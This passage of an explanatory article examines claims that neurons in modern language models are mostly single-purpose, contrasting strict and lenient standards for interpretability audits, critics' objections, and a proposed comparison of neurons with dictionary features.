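| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The middle column is the most informative because it covers the same network as in 2023. The rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, an easier standard, or both, since the neurons haven't changed and the sampling error for 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way.

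Better tools probably explain a good part of the difference, since OpenAI said at the time that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. But the test also changed. In 2023, a label was scored on how well it predicted the neuron's activation on every token, which is hard for a short description to do. Even if a neuron has one main meaning, its label can score poorly, for instance because how strongly the neuron activates depends on something the label leaves out.

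That leaves at most about 20 points that could be explained by Cammarata's further claim that modern models have cleaner neurons because larger networks learn narrower ones. Even those 20 points are uncertain, because the unit being measured changed from neurons to poles.

An earlier Anthropic study had already found an intermediate result using an intermediate standard, whether a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for a neuron. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of that study, reports that this was possible for 35% of neurons in an ordinary model and 60% in a model with a different activation function, SoLU. The summary adds that SoLU may have made some of the remaining features harder to interpret, so a higher share of readable neurons doesn't necessarily make the whole network easier to read.

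Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) reports that a technical companion paper will describe the language-model experiments in detail. How to interpret the 90% depends heavily on those details. If the judge sees only a neuron's top examples, it will probably find a single theme, whatever the neuron does the rest of the time. It also matters whether Goodfire sampled the neurons at random from every layer, and whether the judge knew that the aim was to find one job. Head Topics notes that the shares also depend on the thresholds.

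### One neuron, two verdicts

Take an invented neuron and 20 passages drawn at random from all those on which it fires.

| Subject of the passage | Number | Link to ships' anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Ships' anchors | 12 | |
| Mooring a boat with ropes | 3 | Does the same work |
| News anchors | 3 | Shares the word |
| Tent pegs | 2 | Also hold something in place |

A strict reader might require a single description that fits at least 90% of the passages and little else. "Ships' anchors" fits only 60%. "Things that hold something in place" fits 85%, but it also covers nails, glue and paperweights, which don't activate the neuron. Since neither description meets the standard, the strict reader would call the neuron polysemantic.

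A lenient reader checks whether most passages share one job and whether the rest can be traced back to it. Twelve of the 20 passages share a job and the other eight can each be linked to it, so this reader's verdict is one main job with three small offshoots. The two readers agree about every passage, and their verdicts differ only because they define "one job" differently.

This neuron would get a fairly generous automated detection score. Given the label "ships' anchors", a judge would recognise 60% of the activating passages and presumably reject all the random ones, for a score of 0.80. The median for features in the larger Gemma dictionary that Paulo and colleagues tested was 0.74.

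The lenient standard needs some limit on what counts as a link, because almost any two things have something in common. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on the post, describes a hypothetical neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. Italy produces all of these, though they seem unrelated. The essay offers this as an example of a hidden theme, but Italy produces so many things that the theme would fit a great many random lists. To test whether the theme is real, one would check that the neuron also fires on Parmesan and does not fire on German sports cars.

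*NeuronScope* (2026), a system for labelling neurons that appeared nine months before Cammarata's post, starts from the opposite position. It treats many neurons as responding to several distinct and often unrelated patterns, and attributes overly vague labels to the habit of forcing one description on each neuron. On this view, the anchor neuron would get separate descriptions for ships and newsreaders.

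### The cat, the car and the letter V

Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014, responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. For years it was a standard example of a network packing unrelated concepts into one neuron. Cammarata now thinks that the cats' faces and car fronts are both V shapes. The neuron also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that it doesn't fire on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

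Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours spent studying the model. That speed alone should make readers cautious, since people quickly find themes even where there are none. The pool table and the dobermann are better evidence. "Cats and cars" doesn't predict the pool table, and a theme as loose as "animals and vehicles" would get the dobermann wrong. These examples would be even stronger evidence if he chose them after settling on V shapes, rather than fitting the theme to them.

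He revised the post on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a weaker claim than saying it detects only V shapes.

thezvi quotes his list of five reasons why a neuron can look mixed:

- The tools for examining it are poor.
- The explanations that people build with those tools are poor.
- The network learned badly, because of its design or its training data.
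- The neuron branched out into related things as it learned, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization.
- The network packed unrelated things into the same neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds.

Cammarata thinks that recursive generalization explains most of the apparent mixing that remains in modern models, and that the field was mistaken to bet on superposition. In his example, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually also to "do it yourself", where those two letters never occur together. A reader who saw only the final examples might well call them unrelated, because the link between them is in the neuron's history. The best evidence for this explanation would therefore come from following neurons through training.

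Poor tools can also mislead a judge. One neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on Base64 strings in web addresses and on some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the strings, they contained words with "pr", and the Bengali was also connected to "pr". Base64 hides this from a human reader because it encodes "pro" as "cHJv". A judge who couldn't decode it would have marked the neuron as polysemantic.

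Even without superposition, neurons might not be clean. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron can come to respond to several things. The simplest is that the network's concepts don't line up with its neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and two concepts, with directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The directions are perpendicular and there are no more concepts than neurons, so this is not superposition. Yet the first neuron goes up for both concepts, and the second goes up for one and down for the other. The second neuron would look clean if its poles were counted separately, because each pole responds to only one concept.

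Cammarata also doubts that monosemanticity is quite the right thing to measure. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he now thinks of a neuron as a gate and would rather ask "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". Answering that question requires not only looking at activating examples but also measuring what changes downstream when the neuron fires.

### Who was impressed

The most enthusiastic reactions came largely from outside the field. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the work might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". thezvi quotes Evžen Wybitul complaining that half of his feed was celebration by people from OpenAI who don't work on interpretability, and the other half was interpretability researchers saying that the work was fine. Wybitul put Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study of 16 million GPT-4 features, in the second group. thezvi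 thinks the post is an important update about how networks organise themselves but doesn't show that interpretability will soon be solved.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made the most specific objections. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the post's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. This is the strict reader's complaint about the anchor neuron, and better tools won't settle it because it is about the definition.

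His other objection would stand even if every neuron passed a strict test. Understanding a model also means explaining how its neurons work together, and it is hard to guarantee that the explanation is complete. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. In a model with a million neurons, a 2–4% remainder would also still be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

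Cammarata answers that explanations constrain one another, as in a crossword, so the work gets easier as more of the network is explained. This is plausible for the circuits he describes, but it depends on the first explanations being right. A few wrong explanations held with confidence would make the rest harder to find, and a lenient standard makes such errors more likely.

### What would change for dictionaries

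If neurons turn out to be coherent by a standard that critics accept, dictionaries lose their original justification, and some of their faults become harder to excuse. A neuron is part of the model itself, so it doesn't depend on the seed of a second training run and leaves no reconstruction error, and no sparsity penalty trains it not to fire on the word "short". Researchers also wouldn't have to train a dictionary for every layer.

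Dictionaries would still have some uses. Many concepts that people want to find may have no neuron of their own, as with Arabic script in Anthropic's one-layer model. Cammarata likewise expects deception to consist of smaller building blocks. He proposes understanding the whole network first and then measuring the part of interest. A dictionary offers a shortcut to the concept, though it can be unreliable. Dictionaries also describe each token with far fewer active units, so they are quicker to read even if the units are no cleaner.

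In DECODE, experts classed 45–51% of a dictionary's features as well explained, but this figure can't be compared directly with the 90% for neurons because DECODE's standard was stricter. Its experts wanted an explanation that fitted all of a feature's examples. The anchor neuron would probably have failed that standard, and many of the features the experts rejected might have passed the neuron audit as having one main job with offshoots.

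A fair comparison would test neurons and dictionary features in the same way. Researchers could take a single layer of Qwen3-32B, train a dictionary on its neurons' activations, and draw 200 neuron poles and 200 features at random. For each unit, they would sample passages from its whole range of strengths and present them in the same format. The same judge would read all the passages without knowing which kind of unit they came from. With 200 of each, a difference between 90% and 80% would be clearly larger than chance.

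The judge would also need to apply both the strict and the lenient standard to every unit. If neurons do as well as features under the lenient standard but much worse under the strict one, Cammarata and his critics may both be describing the same neurons correctly. The judge should test each proposed job on new passages, including near misses, so that a theme as loose as "made in Italy" can be rejected if it doesn't hold up.

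Finally, the test should include 200 random directions through the same layer, since random directions looked as coherent as real neurons in BERT. If most random directions in Qwen also had "one main job", the 90% figure would reflect how easy the standard is to meet more than any property of the neurons.
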